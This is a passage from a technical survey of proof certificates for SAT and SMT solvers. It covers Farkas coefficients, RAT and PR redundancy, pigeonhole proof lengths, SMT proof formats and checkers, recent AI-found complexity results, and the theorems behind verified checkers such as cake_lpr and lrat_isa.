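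Step 6 is the theory lemma. The certificate justifies it with a short derivation showing that p(a) and p(b) apply the same symbol and that their arguments are equal by the premise a = b. The checker follows the derivation and adds the clause. In the last step, it goes through the hints as an LRAT checker would: a = b is true, p(a) is true, clause 6 makes E true, clause 7 makes p(b) true, and clause 5 is then false. Without step 6 there would be no conflict, because a SAT solver could make E false.

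The format also has steps for quantifier instances, linear arithmetic, rounding of integer bounds, and named axioms, such as those for integer division. To check a rewriting step, a verified program converts both sides of the claimed equation to the same polynomial form and compares them. A proof can introduce a new symbol only in a step that defines it or uses it to name something that exists according to the formula, and the checker confirms that the symbol is new.

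Where z3 cannot yet justify a step, it writes an explicit "hole", which always fails the check. The checker ignores failed steps that the empty clause doesn't depend on, but a single hole among the steps it does depend on leaves the query uncertified. The checker also requires every assumption that the proof uses to be a current part of the query. This guards against a valid refutation of the wrong problem. Philipp found such a refutation among Sundance's proofs.

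### Arithmetic lemmas and Farkas coefficients

For linear arithmetic over the real numbers, a few multipliers are enough evidence. Hitarth, Codel and colleagues (2024), in *Extending DRAT to SMT*, use the lemma

x/2 ≥ 0 ∨ x < 0

as an example. To check it, a program assumes that both parts are false, which gives −x/2 > 0 and x ≥ 0. Multiplying the first inequality by 2, the second by 1, and adding them gives

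2 · (−x/2) + 1 · x > 0, that is, 0 > 0.

No value of x can satisfy both inequalities, because it would also satisfy their sum. The multipliers 2 and 1 are called Farkas coefficients. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear inequalities is unsatisfiable over the reals exactly when some non-negative multiples of them, possibly together with the inequality 1 > 0, add up to something plainly false such as 0 > 0. The clause x > 0 ∨ x < 0 fails at x = 0, so it is not a valid lemma and has no such coefficients.

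Finding the coefficients requires solving a linear program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Hitarth and colleagues therefore split the work, much as drat-trim and a verified LRAT checker do. An untrusted program finds the coefficients after the solver has finished, and a validator of about 1,300 lines checks them. They proved the validator correct in the Lean proof assistant.

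Proofs about integers need one more kind of step. The inequalities i ≤ j₀ < i + 1 and j₀ ≠ i from the loop example have real solutions, so no coefficients can refute them. Philipp's format allows the certificate to round j₀ < i + 1 to j₀ ≤ i. Ordinary reasoning about inequalities then finishes the argument.

### Why RAT fails when theories are present

The argument for RAT relied on flipping the value of one variable while leaving all the others alone. In an SMT problem the variables stand for statements about the same objects, and flipping one may contradict another. Hitarth and colleagues give an example with three clauses:

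¬p ∨ q,  p ∨ r,  q ∨ ¬r

where p means x < 0, q means x ≥ 1 and r means x ≥ 2. The value x = 2 satisfies all three, making p false and the others true.

The one-literal clause p nevertheless passes the RAT test. Only ¬p ∨ q contains ¬p, so the checker has to test p ∨ q. If p and q are both false, r must be true, which makes q ∨ ¬r false and gives the conflict the test requires. Adding p is fine for a SAT solver, since p and q can both be true. But here p means that x is negative, and ¬p ∨ q then requires x to be at least 1, so adding p makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

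RUP is still safe because it adds only clauses that follow from those already present. Hitarth and colleagues therefore restrict drat-trim to RUP steps, and Philipp's SMT format has no RAT steps.

### Turning bit-vectors into SAT

Program verifiers often have to reason about integers as a machine stores them, in a fixed number of bits. These are called bit-vectors in SMT, and solvers can translate queries about them entirely into SAT. The translation, known as bit-blasting, uses one Boolean variable for each bit and describes each operation as a circuit of logic gates.

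In the query x + x = 1, let b be the lowest bit of x and s the lowest bit of the sum. The bit s is true when exactly one of the two lowest bits being added is true. Here both are b, so the circuit gives the clauses ¬s ∨ b and ¬s ∨ ¬b. The right-hand side requires s to be true. Unit propagation then makes b true, which makes ¬s ∨ ¬b false, so the certificate has a single line, the empty clause.

No theory is left after the translation, so RAT steps are sound again and the SAT solver can write ordinary LRAT. The translation still needs justification. Philipp's agents proved in Isabelle that the clauses are unsatisfiable exactly when the bit-vector formula is, and the theorem covers multiplication, division and shifts. They extended the method to floating-point addition, subtraction and multiplication, but only for the usual rounding mode.

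Floating-point arithmetic is easy to translate incorrectly. For example, "not a number" has several possible bit patterns, and Philipp found that choosing one fixed pattern would be unsound under z3's interpretation of the standard. His translator instead introduces new bits that can form any permitted pattern.

### Proof trees, and who checks them

Most earlier SMT certificates are trees of small inference steps, each labelled with the rule it uses, rather than lists of clauses. The Alethe format has a fixed set of rules for a fixed set of theories. The solvers veriT and cvc5 can write certificates in this format, and the program Carcara checks them.

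LFSC and Eunoia are more flexible. Each is a language for stating proof rules. The checker reads the rules from a file, so developers can add rules without rebuilding it. In LFSC, a rule can include a small program called a "side condition". The checker runs this program every time a proof uses the rule and rejects the step if the program fails (*Extending SMTCoq, a Certified Checker for SMT (Extended Abstract)*, 2016). Cvc5's own rules, the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), are written in Eunoia and have a fast C++ checker called Ethos. In *Lean-SMT*, Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) count the rule file as part of Ethos's trusted base, since a wrong rule would let a wrong proof through.

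Proof assistants offer stronger guarantees. SMTCoq is a checker proved correct in Coq (now called Rocq). The Lean tool lean-smt instead replays a cvc5 proof by turning each step into a Lean proof that Lean's small kernel checks. Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which sends users' proof goals to outside provers, replays veriT's proofs in the same way.

| Format and checker | Theories covered | Steps left unjustified | Verified checker? |
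|---|---|---|---|
| Alethe, Carcara | fewer than CPC | some steps that Carcara skips | no |
| CPC in Eunoia, Ethos | nearly all of cvc5's | holes in some proofs | no |
| LFSC and its checker | depends on the rule file | steps with no rule in the file | no |
| SMTCoq | a smaller range than lean-smt | none | yes, in Coq |
| lean-smt | functions, linear arithmetic, quantifiers | steps it cannot replay, left to the user | Lean's kernel checks each proof |
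| Isabelle with veriT | goals that Sledgehammer can translate | none in an accepted proof | Isabelle's kernel checks each proof |
| Sundance's clausal proofs, Valido | functions, linear arithmetic, datatypes, quantifiers | conversion to clauses | in part |
| Philipp's z3 format | what Verus needs, with bit-vectors handled separately | none in a certified query | yes, two for most queries |

Shah and colleagues list a newer CPC checker, Logos, which its developer describes as verified. In *eo2lp*, Dunne and Burel (2026) are translating Eunoia proofs for LambdaPi, a proof checker with a small code base. In *Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB*, Cailler, Delorme and Tourret (2026) needed certificates for the equivalence of quantum circuits and wanted to recheck them in LambdaPi or Isabelle, so they chose cvc5 over z3 for the proofs it can produce.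 The translators don't yet support every kind of proof step, but they support enough for these circuits.

### How much the checkers cover

Mohamed and colleagues compared Ethos, lean-smt and SMTCoq on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from the 2024 SMT competition, with 20 minutes for solving and checking together. They used only problems in theories that lean-smt supports, so the set contains no bit-vectors, floating-point numbers or strings. The table counts only proofs without holes.

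| Solver and checker | All problems (24,817) | Without quantifiers (11,804) |
|---|---|---|
| cvc5 and Ethos | 18,018 | 6,892 |
| cvc5 and lean-smt | 14,099 | 4,869 |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 |

The paper's headline figures include proofs with holes, so they are higher than the figures for complete proofs. Ethos accepted 98% of the proofs that cvc5 produced, but only 84% were both accepted and complete. For lean-smt, the figures are 71% and 65%.

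SMTCoq's total is low mostly because of its solver. SMTCoq accepted every proof it received, but it can read only proofs from versions of veriT up to 2016. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this restriction to the rigidity of a fully verified checker, since any change to the proof format means proving the checker's correctness theorem again. On problems without quantifiers, though, SMTCoq was fast and certified nearly as many as lean-smt.

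Replaying is easier to keep up to date, because a change to one proof rule affects only the code that replays that rule. CPC has more than 660 rules, of which lean-smt handles about 200. Most of those 200 correspond directly to Lean theorems. The developers wrote small proof-search programs for 37 rules, and for five they wrote procedures that they proved correct in Lean, such as one that decides whether two polynomials are equal. Replaying takes longer than running Ethos, but usually less than ten times as long.

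Lean-smt does better on the goals it was designed for. On 5,000 problems that Sledgehammer generated from Isabelle proofs, cvc5 produced 2,868 proofs, and lean-smt accepted 2,847 of them without holes. Replaying took less than a second for 98% of the problems. Isabelle replayed 2,180 of the 2,211 proofs that veriT produced, so here too most failures occurred because the solver produced no proof, rather than because the checker could not replay one.

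### Sundance and the cost of clausal proofs

Detailed proof trees can slow a solver down badly. Hitarth and colleagues proposed a format with less overhead, eDRAT, which is DRAT with extra lines for theory lemmas and for what the variables mean. Their tool Valido checks the clauses with drat-trim, treating the lemmas as given, and then checks each lemma that the refutation depends on. In linear real arithmetic, refutations depended on only about one lemma in eight.

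eDRAT has been added to cvc5 and compared with LFSC and with ALF, a forerunner of Eunoia. On unsatisfiable problems in linear real arithmetic, eDRAT changed the running time by about 1%, while ALF nearly doubled it and LFSC multiplied it by 2.7. On problems about functions and equality, eDRAT added 27% to the running time, or less than 10% when the many problems that take only milliseconds are excluded. ALF made cvc5 7 times slower, and LFSC made it 17 times slower.

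The last comparison overstates eDRAT's advantage, because part of the saving comes from proving less. When cvc5 writes LFSC or ALF, it has to switch off symmetry breaking, a useful preprocessing step, because it can't justify that step in those formats. It can leave symmetry breaking on with eDRAT, which records no preprocessing. Hitarth and colleagues suggest several ways to verify the preprocessing, including a separate certificate for it and a preprocessor with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

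Sundance, the solver that Shah and colleagues built for program verification, largely avoids the problem by doing little preprocessing. It has 13,612 lines of code, compared with 519,367 for z3 and 358,294 for cvc5. Its modules for arithmetic, functions and quantifiers affect the SAT search only by adding clauses, so the solver can produce a certificate by logging those clauses as they arrive. Shah and colleagues extended eDRAT with steps for quantifier instances and new names. Sundance writes a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer.

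They tested it on queries from the verifiers Verus, Dafny and F*, with a 60-second limit. They had not used these Verus queries during development.

| Solver | Verus (4,086) | Dafny (11,674) | F* (3,195) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundance, with proofs | 90.2% | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| cvc5, with proofs | 95.3% | 69.8% | 54.9% |
| z3, with proofs | 97.7% | 66.5% | 97.7% |
| z3, without proofs | 99.8% | 98.0% | 97.8% |

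The queries are biased towards z3 because they come from projects whose developers had already verified them with z3 and would have rewritten any it couldn't solve. Even so, z3 could no longer solve almost a third of the Dafny queries when its built-in proofs were turned on. Those proofs are in z3's own older format, which is coarse and doesn't cover all of z3's theories, so the queries it solved with proofs on are not necessarily certified.

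Valido accepted every Sundance proof except one, on which it ran out of time. This is strong evidence that the format is practical. However, Valido's check gives a weaker guarantee than a verified LRAT check, because the conversion of the query into clauses remains unchecked and Valido can now pass theory lemmas to other SMT solvers. When it does, the result again depends on an unverified solver, although on a much smaller problem than the original.

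### Philipp's 3,726 queries

Philipp's result is the most complete of its kind so far. Verified checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 Rust crates (software packages). Two separately written SMT checkers both accepted 3,710 of the queries, and the bit-blasting chain handled the other 16.

However, Philipp warns that this shows only that the format covers the code it was built for. None of the 20 crates came from outside the project. Three are the project's own checkers, which account for 3,533 (95%) of the queries. The other 17 are small examples. Nine came from one of his earlier tutorials, and an agent wrote the other eight to explore Verus's features before the format existed. His parsers accept only the part of the SMT language that Verus uses, and queries that use strings or a separate theory of arrays come back as "not certified".

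A separate run on Verus's standard library, which is not Philipp's code, gives a better indication of wider coverage. His tools certified 95.9% of the library's proof obligations. The remaining 87 still rely on Z3's result alone, and are mostly in nonlinear arithmetic and in a part of the library for reasoning about real-valued resources.

### When "satisfiable" is hard to certify

A satisfying assignment is a perfectly good certificate for a SAT formula. With quantifiers this can break down. Ratschan, Nugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Satisfiability Certification for Universal Quantifiers and Uninterpreted Function Symbols*, give a very simple example over the integers:

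f(0) = 0, and f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1 for every x.

The function f(x) = x satisfies it. But f has infinitely many values, so a solver can't print them all, and the usual method of building a solution value by value never finishes.

Ratschan and colleagues certify such formulas by induction. The certificate fixes values that satisfy the formula on a finite interval of integers. It must also show that the solution can always be extended by one integer in either direction, by choosing a value that no earlier step has fixed. In the example, going up sets f(x + 1) to f(x) + 1, and going down sets f(x) to f(x + 1) − 1. For the formulas they treat, the interval alone can serve as the certificate, because a decision procedure for linear integer arithmetic can confirm that the extension works. Such a procedure is much more complicated than a pass through a list of clauses.

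They wrote 28 satisfiable test problems, restricted for simplicity to non-negative x, and their program solved all of them almost instantly. Given ten minutes per problem, z3 solved 4 and cvc5 solved none. A mode of cvc5 that searches for a formula defining the function solved 15. It failed on f(0) = 1 with f(x + 1) = 2 · f(x), whose solution is 2^x, probably because it doesn't try expressions with powers. All 28 problems meet the conditions that the new method needs, and each has only one quantified variable, so they demonstrate the idea but don't show how often it would help in practice.

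Justifying an "unsatisfiable" answer can also require induction. Suppose that f(0) = 0, that f(c) ≠ 0 for some integer c, and that f(x) = f(x + 1) for every integer x. The last condition makes f constant, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Yet any finite set of instances of that condition can be satisfied together with the other two conditions by choosing c far enough from 0. No certificate that consists only of quantifier instances, theory lemmas and clauses derived from them can therefore refute this formula.

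## How long a certificate has to be

Every unsatisfiable Boolean formula has a certificate. In the worst case, a solver can assign values to one variable after another until it has covered all 2^n assignments to the formula's n variables, logging a clause for each branch that fails. Checking this log takes modest time relative to its length, but if the log grows exponentially with the size of the formula, so does the time needed to check it.

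When a solver logs its own steps, its running time limits the length of the log. Length is a problem in two cases. In the first, even the shortest certificate is so long that no solver of this kind could finish. In the second, the solver finds the answer quickly using reasoning that takes many clauses to express, so the log would be far longer than the computation.

### Proof systems and NP versus coNP

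Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave the general definition of a certificate format in 1979. A propositional proof system is a program V that reads a formula F and a candidate proof P and meets three conditions:

- V finishes in time polynomial in the combined length of F and P.
- If V accepts any P for F, then F is unsatisfiable.
- For every unsatisfiable F, there is some P that V accepts.

Cook and Reckhow wrote about proving that formulas are always true, which is equivalent to refuting their negations. DRAT and LRAT, each with a correct checker, fit the definition. The definition does not limit the length of P.

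Cook and Reckhow showed that a proof system with short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula exists exactly when NP = coNP, where "short" means polynomial in the length of the formula. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions, such as satisfiability, whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a program can check quickly. coNP is the class whose "no" answers have such evidence. If some proof system always had short proofs, "unsatisfiable" answers would have short evidence too. The two classes would then be equal, because every question in coNP translates into a question about unsatisfiability. Conversely, if the classes are equal, unsatisfiability has short evidence, and the program that checks this evidence is the proof system.

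Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP and coNP differ. If they do, every certificate format has formulas with only very long certificates. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because a question in P, meaning one a program can answer quickly, stays in P when its "yes" and "no" answers are swapped. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Lance Fortnow still described P versus NP as open and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". AI systems have come closer to a proof than that might suggest. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. In response, Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

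### Why resolution needs exponentially many steps to count pigeons

Much more is known about particular proof systems. Resolution matters most here because a certificate with only RUP steps is a compressed resolution proof. Each RUP step expands into at most n resolution steps for a formula with n variables. If a formula has only exponentially long resolution proofs, its RUP certificates are also exponentially long, and any solver that learns clauses only from conflicts takes exponential time on it.

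The classic example states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole. The variable p(i,j) means that pigeon i sits in hole j, and the clauses are:

```
p(i,1) ∨ p(i,2) ∨ ... ∨ p(i,n)     for each pigeon i
¬p(i,j) ∨ ¬p(k,j)                  for each hole j and each pair of pigeons i, k
```

The pigeonhole formula for 21 pigeons and 20 holes has only 420 variables and 4,221 clauses. It is unsatisfiable because there are more pigeons than holes, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proofs for such formulas grows exponentially with the number of holes, n. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later found a simpler argument, which shows that a proof needs at least 2^(n/20) clauses.

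Their argument uses only assignments that put n pigeons into n different holes and leave one pigeon out. Every hole is then full, so "pigeon i is not in hole j" means the same as "some other pigeon is in hole j", and every clause can be rewritten without negations. Each clause's score is the smallest number of pigeon clauses (those in the first line above) that together imply it under these assignments. Hole clauses score 0 and pigeon clauses score 1. The empty clause scores n + 1, because each assignment violates only the clause of the pigeon it leaves out. A clause derived by resolution scores at most the sum of its parents' scores, and so at most twice the higher of the two. Some clause C in the proof must therefore score between a third and two thirds of n + 1.

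This clause C has to be very long. Let S be a smallest set of pigeons whose clauses imply C. For each pigeon i in S, some assignment leaves i out and makes C false, since otherwise i could be removed from S. If i then takes the hole of any pigeon k outside S, every pigeon in S has a hole, so C must be true. The only variable that becomes true is the one that puts i in that hole, so C contains it. C contains such a variable for every i in S and every k outside S, which amounts to at least two ninths of all the variables.

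Call a clause long if it contains at least a tenth of the variables, and suppose a proof has fewer than 2^(n/20) long clauses. Some variable appears in at least a tenth of them. Setting that variable to true puts one pigeon in one hole, satisfies every clause that contains the variable, and leaves a proof for one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. After about n/3 such placements, no long clause remains. About two thirds of the pigeons are still unplaced, so the argument about C applies to them as well. Beame and Pitassi chose the numbers so that the clause it requires would still count as long, which is a contradiction.

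### Cook's new variables, and the strength of DRAT

Cook had already found a short proof in 1976, using the new variables of extended resolution. His definitions turn the problem with n + 1 pigeons and n holes into one with n pigeons and n − 1 holes. For each of the first n pigeons and the first n − 1 holes, a new variable q(i,j) stands for

p(i,j) ∨ (p(i,n) ∧ p(n+1,j))

In other words, a pigeon stays where it is unless it sits in the last hole, in which case it moves to the last pigeon's hole. If the original arrangement were possible, the new one would be too. A few resolution steps per clause derive the smaller pigeonhole formula in terms of q. Repeating this leaves two pigeons and one hole, an obvious contradiction. The proof has on the order of n⁴ clauses and n³ new variables.

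Since RAT covers extended resolution, a DRAT certificate can express Cook's proof. Conversely, Benjamin Kiesl, Adrián Rebola-Pardo and Marijn Heule showed in 2018 that extended resolution can reproduce any DRAT certificate with at most polynomial growth. In this sense the two are equally strong. Both are also very strong, and nobody has proved that any family of formulas needs more than polynomially long proofs in either.

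That makes DRAT a good choice of format, but it doesn't help a solver find the short proof. Choosing useful definitions is hard, and solvers introduce new variables only in a few special patterns. Even for plain resolution, Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Clause-learning solvers are already slow on pigeonhole formulas with a dozen or so holes, although the checkers would accept a short certificate if one were supplied.

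### Propagation redundancy

Heule, Kiesl and Biere found in 2017 that pigeonhole formulas have short proofs without new variables if the proof can use a more general rule than RAT. The checker justifies a RAT clause by flipping one variable, but moving a pigeon to another hole changes at least two variables, and swapping two pigeons changes four.

Some notation is needed for the new rule, propagation redundancy (PR). For an assignment α to some of the variables, F|α is what remains of the formula F after deleting the clauses that α makes true and removing from the others the literals that α makes false. Let C be the clause to add and α the assignment that makes all its literals false. C is propagation redundant if there is an assignment ω, called the witness, that makes C true and satisfies

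F|α ⊢₁ F|ω

which means that every clause of F|ω passes the RUP test for F|α.

The witness ω shows how to repair any solution of F that makes C false. Such a solution agrees with α. Overwriting it with the values in ω makes C true, along with every clause of F that ω satisfies. F|α implies what remains of each other clause, so the old solution already made that part true. The remaining literals involve no variable that ω sets, so that part is still true after the change. The repaired assignment therefore satisfies both F and C. RAT is the special case in which ω equals α except for the value of the pivot.

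Take five pigeons and four holes. The proof begins by adding

¬p(1,4) ∨ ¬p(5,1)

which forbids having pigeon 1 in hole 4 and pigeon 5 in hole 1 at the same time. The witness swaps the two pigeons, making p(1,4) and p(5,1) false and p(1,1) and p(5,4) true. Both pigeons still have a hole. The swap could only cause trouble if pigeon 2, 3 or 4 were in hole 1 or hole 4, but both holes were full before the swap, so unit propagation excludes this and the clause passes.

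The same argument works for pigeon 5 in hole 2 or 3. Once the proof has these clauses, pigeon 1 cannot be in hole 4, because pigeon 5 would have no hole left. The clause ¬p(1,4) therefore passes RUP. After the same steps for pigeons 2, 3 and 4, the first four pigeons have only three holes left, and the proof repeats the process on this smaller problem. With n holes, it adds 1² + 2² + … + n² clauses, including the empty one at the end. For 20 holes, that is 2,870 clauses, fewer than the formula contains.

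In a certificate, the witness follows the clause on the same line so that the checker doesn't have to find it. Deciding whether a clause has a witness is NP-complete. The LPR format, which the verified checker cake_lpr reads, also includes LRAT's hints. An untrusted program can supply both the witnesses and the hints.

DRAT can prove everything that PR can. In 2018, Heule and Biere showed how to turn a PR proof into a DRAT proof with a single extra variable, though the file gets longer. A year later, Sam Buss and Neil Thapen found that the extra variable is unnecessary if the proof may delete clauses and grow polynomially. Deletion lines, originally added to save time, therefore also add deductive power. Without them and without new variables, RAT needs exponentially long proofs for some formulas that have short PR refutations.

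### Parity, counting and symmetry

The pigeonhole formulas are artificial, but arguments about counting, parity and symmetry turn up in timetables, circuits and combinatorics. Some solvers have special procedures for all three, whose steps are awkward to log as clauses.

Parity is the most extreme case. Stating that an odd number of k variables are true takes 2^(k−1) clauses, one for each forbidden combination of values. Three variables need 4 clauses, and 20 variables need 524,288. A solver that uses Gaussian elimination adds two such equations in one step, while a clause log must contain a derivation of every clause in the result. DRAT allows long equations to be split into short ones with new variables, but this makes the log longer and the logging code more complicated. Without new variables, a short proof may not exist. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that certain systems of parity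 equations, which Gaussian elimination solves easily, have only exponentially long resolution proofs.

Pseudo-Boolean proof logging replaces clauses with linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. For example, x ∨ y becomes x + y ≥ 1, and ¬x ∨ ¬y becomes x + y ≤ 1. The basic rules, known as cutting planes, allow adding inequalities, multiplying them by positive whole numbers, and dividing them with rounding. VeriPB is the main checker for these logs, which Vandesande and colleagues' certified MaxSAT solver produces.

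For three pigeons and two holes, let a, b and c mean that each pigeon is in the first hole, and a′, b′ and c′ that it is in the second. The proof runs as follows:

```
a + b ≤ 1,  a + c ≤ 1,  b + c ≤ 1      clauses for the first hole
2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3                       add them
a + b + c ≤ 1                          divide by 2 and round down
a' + b' + c' ≤ 1                       the same for the second hole
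a + b + c + a' + b' + c' ≤ 2           add the last two
a + b + c + a' + b' + c' ≥ 3           add the three pigeon clauses
0 ≥ 1                                  subtract
```

Rounding is sound because a + b + c is a whole number and so cannot be 1.5. The third line bounds the number of pigeons in the hole, and resolution has no compact way to express such a bound. For n holes, the number of steps is polynomial in n.

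To log parity reasoning, the solver also introduces a variable t and writes "an odd number of x, y and z are true" as x + y + z = 2t + 1. Adding two such equations gives any shared variable the coefficient 2, so that variable no longer affects whether the sum is odd or even. Each step of Gaussian elimination then takes roughly one addition, however many variables the equation has.

Handling symmetry requires a stronger version of PR called substitution redundancy, which Buss and Thapen introduced. Its witness can replace a variable with another variable, or with true or false. Suppose a solver wants to assume that pigeon 2 is not in hole 1, because pigeons 1 and 2 are interchangeable. If pigeon 2 is in hole 1, the solver would swap the two pigeons. A PR witness would have to name the hole that pigeon 1 came from, which the clause ¬p(2,1) does not specify. A substitution exchanges p(1,j) with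 p(2,j) for every j. This leaves the pigeonhole formula unchanged and turns the new clause into ¬p(1,1), which is true because pigeon 2 occupied hole 1 before the swap.

VeriPB uses the same idea for inequalities. To add a constraint C to a set of constraints F, the log supplies a substitution ω and shows that

F ∧ ¬C ⊢ (F ∧ C)|ω

If unit propagation can't establish this, the log can include a cutting-planes derivation. Formulas with many symmetries remain difficult, because the first added constraint makes the formula asymmetric and the next swap may violate that constraint. Bart Bogaerts, Stephan Gocht, Ciaran McCreesh and Jakob Nordström solved this in 2022 with a "dominance" rule. The log fixes an ordering of all assignments, and each swap has to produce a smaller assignment that still satisfies the original constraints. The swap may violate constraints that the rule added earlier, because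 the smallest solution of the original formula satisfies them all.

Stronger proof rules need more complicated checkers. VeriPB handles this complexity in much the same way as drat-trim. It translates a solver's log into a more explicit one, which a verified checker called CakePB then checks.

### AI systems refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at two companies independently disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of three literals, needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst formulas with n variables. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced one refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented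 the other a day later. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both results have proofs in Lean.

The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, which means that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. They even count the satisfying assignments. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's bound, apart from a polynomial factor, as

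2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero, but extremely slowly. For a million variables, it is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, and the O notation omits a constant that makes the bound worse.

Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Better versions are possible, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm built on the same recursive scheme gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat clause learning in practice.

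The theoretical consequences are larger, since hundreds of results about other problems assumed the hypothesis. Many may survive in weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point to an older hypothesis that remains plausible. It rules out algorithms that solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0.

The refutation doesn't change the limits of existing solvers, because those limits never depended on the hypothesis. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random 3-SAT formulas with n variables, and a fixed ratio of clauses to variables high enough to make them almost certainly unsatisfiable, almost always need at least 2^(cn) resolution steps, for some positive constant c. Plain clause learning produces resolution proofs, so it can't do better on these formulas, however it chooses its guesses. A complete record of a run of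 OpenAI's new algorithm would also be a certificate, and for large enough random formulas it would be shorter than any resolution proof. For any formula that fits in a computer's memory, though, that record would be an exhaustive list of cases.

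## What the verified checkers prove, and what remains trusted

Researchers have proved in a proof assistant that several checkers accept only unsatisfiable formulas. Such a proof may not cover the whole program that a user runs. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, point out that bugs can still enter after the checking algorithm has been verified. An unverified tool usually translates the algorithm into a programming language, programmers add code for reading files and printing results, and an unverified compiler compiles everything to machine code.

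The theorems also cover only acceptance, so a program that rejected every certificate would satisfy all of them. In *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking*, Lammich considers the converse, that the checker accepts every valid certificate, less interesting because a solver may fail to produce a valid certificate anyway. Instead of proving it, he tested his checker on 151 competition problems, and it accepted the certificates for all of them.

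### cake_lpr, verified down to machine code

The theorem about cake_lpr, the checker for PR proofs, reaches further down than those about the other checkers here. For a run on a formula file and a certificate file, it amounts to this:

> If the cake_lpr machine code prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", then the formula file exists, its text parses as a formula, and no assignment satisfies that formula.

The theorem's conclusion doesn't mention the certificate, so it holds regardless of who wrote the certificate or whether it contains errors. The theorem also guarantees that the program never crashes, though it may run out of memory, and that it prints nothing to standard output when a check fails. Error messages go to a separate channel.

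Tan, Heule and Myreen list the assumptions in *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*. The machine code must be in the memory of a computer that behaves like a mathematical model of an x64 processor. The command line and files must be well-formed according to another model, and the operating system must read and write as that model prescribes. Nobody can prove that a physical computer fits these models.

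CakeML is a programming language whose meaning researchers have defined in the proof assistant HOL4. Its compiler has its own theorem there: the machine code does what the source program does, except that it may run out of memory. Tan and colleagues produced cake_lpr's machine code inside HOL4 and joined the compiler's theorem to their own, which gives a chain of implications:

```
the machine code prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT"
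=> the CakeML program prints it              (compiler theorem)
=> the checking algorithm answers "yes"      (proof about the program)
=> the formula has a valid PR proof          (proof about the algorithm)
=> the formula is unsatisfiable              (proof about the PR rule)
```

The compiler appears only inside the proof, so users don't have to trust it separately.

The weakest part of the statement is the word "parses". The theorem about cake_lpr's parser says that printing any well-formed formula in DIMACS, the text format used for input formulas, and parsing the result returns the same formula. This rules out a parser that loses clauses from a file printed this way, but it doesn't establish what the parser does with files the printer would not produce.

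Very large proofs need many runs of the checker on different machines, and someone could easily give one machine the wrong file. To catch this mistake, cake_lpr prints a fingerprint of the formula and proof files after each successful run, along with the range of proof lines it has checked. A final run confirms that the fingerprints agree and that the ranges cover the whole proof. The theorem for this mode covers the combined result but assumes that the user set up every machine correctly. The fingerprints guard only against accidents, since Tan and colleagues proved nothing about how hard they are to forge.

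### lrat_isa and the meaning of the input file

Lammich's checker, lrat_isa, has a weaker guarantee at the bottom and a stronger one at the top. He verified it in Isabelle down to LLVM code, a low-level language that many compilers use as a stage on the way to machine code. If c is the sequence of bytes in the formula file, the theorem is:

result ≠ 0 ⇒ there is a formula F such that (c, F) ∈ g_dimacs and F is unsatisfiable

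g_dimacs is a formal grammar for the DIMACS format. It pairs each valid text with the formula it represents, and Lammich proved that no text represents two formulas. The grammar is about 20 short lines, so a reader can compare it with the format's description. It ignores the variable and clause counts in the header line, so lrat_isa may not detect that a file is missing clauses at the end. This is harmless because a refutation of the remaining clauses also refutes the full list.

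lrat_isa reads the certificate by calling ordinary C code. Lammich's specification allows that code to return any bytes, so the proof has to hold for all of them. Verification also let him take some shortcuts in the code. When a hint leads to a clause with only one literal that isn't false, lrat_isa sets that literal to true without checking whether it is already true or unassigned. The proof shows that this is safe in both cases.

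The theorem does not cover two parts: the LLVM compiler and a small C program that loads the formula, calls the checker and prints the answer. lrat_isa accepts only RUP steps, which is enough for most current solvers. Lammich estimates that the C++ prototypes took about 40 hours of work and the verified version another 200.

### The ACL2, Coq and Lean checkers

The theorems for the two original LRAT checkers are about functions, not about files or machine code. ACL2 is a theorem prover built on the programming language Lisp. In its version, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues proved that if a data structure represents a formula and another passes the test for a refutation, then no assignment satisfies the formula. Separate code first has to read the files and build those data structures. The Coq theorem is similar:

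for every formula c and every oracle O: refute(c, O) = true ⇒ c is unsatisfiable

The "oracle" is whatever supplies the certificate's steps. Since the theorem covers every oracle, errors in the code that feeds the certificate to the checker cannot cause a wrong acceptance, but errors in the code that reads the formula can.

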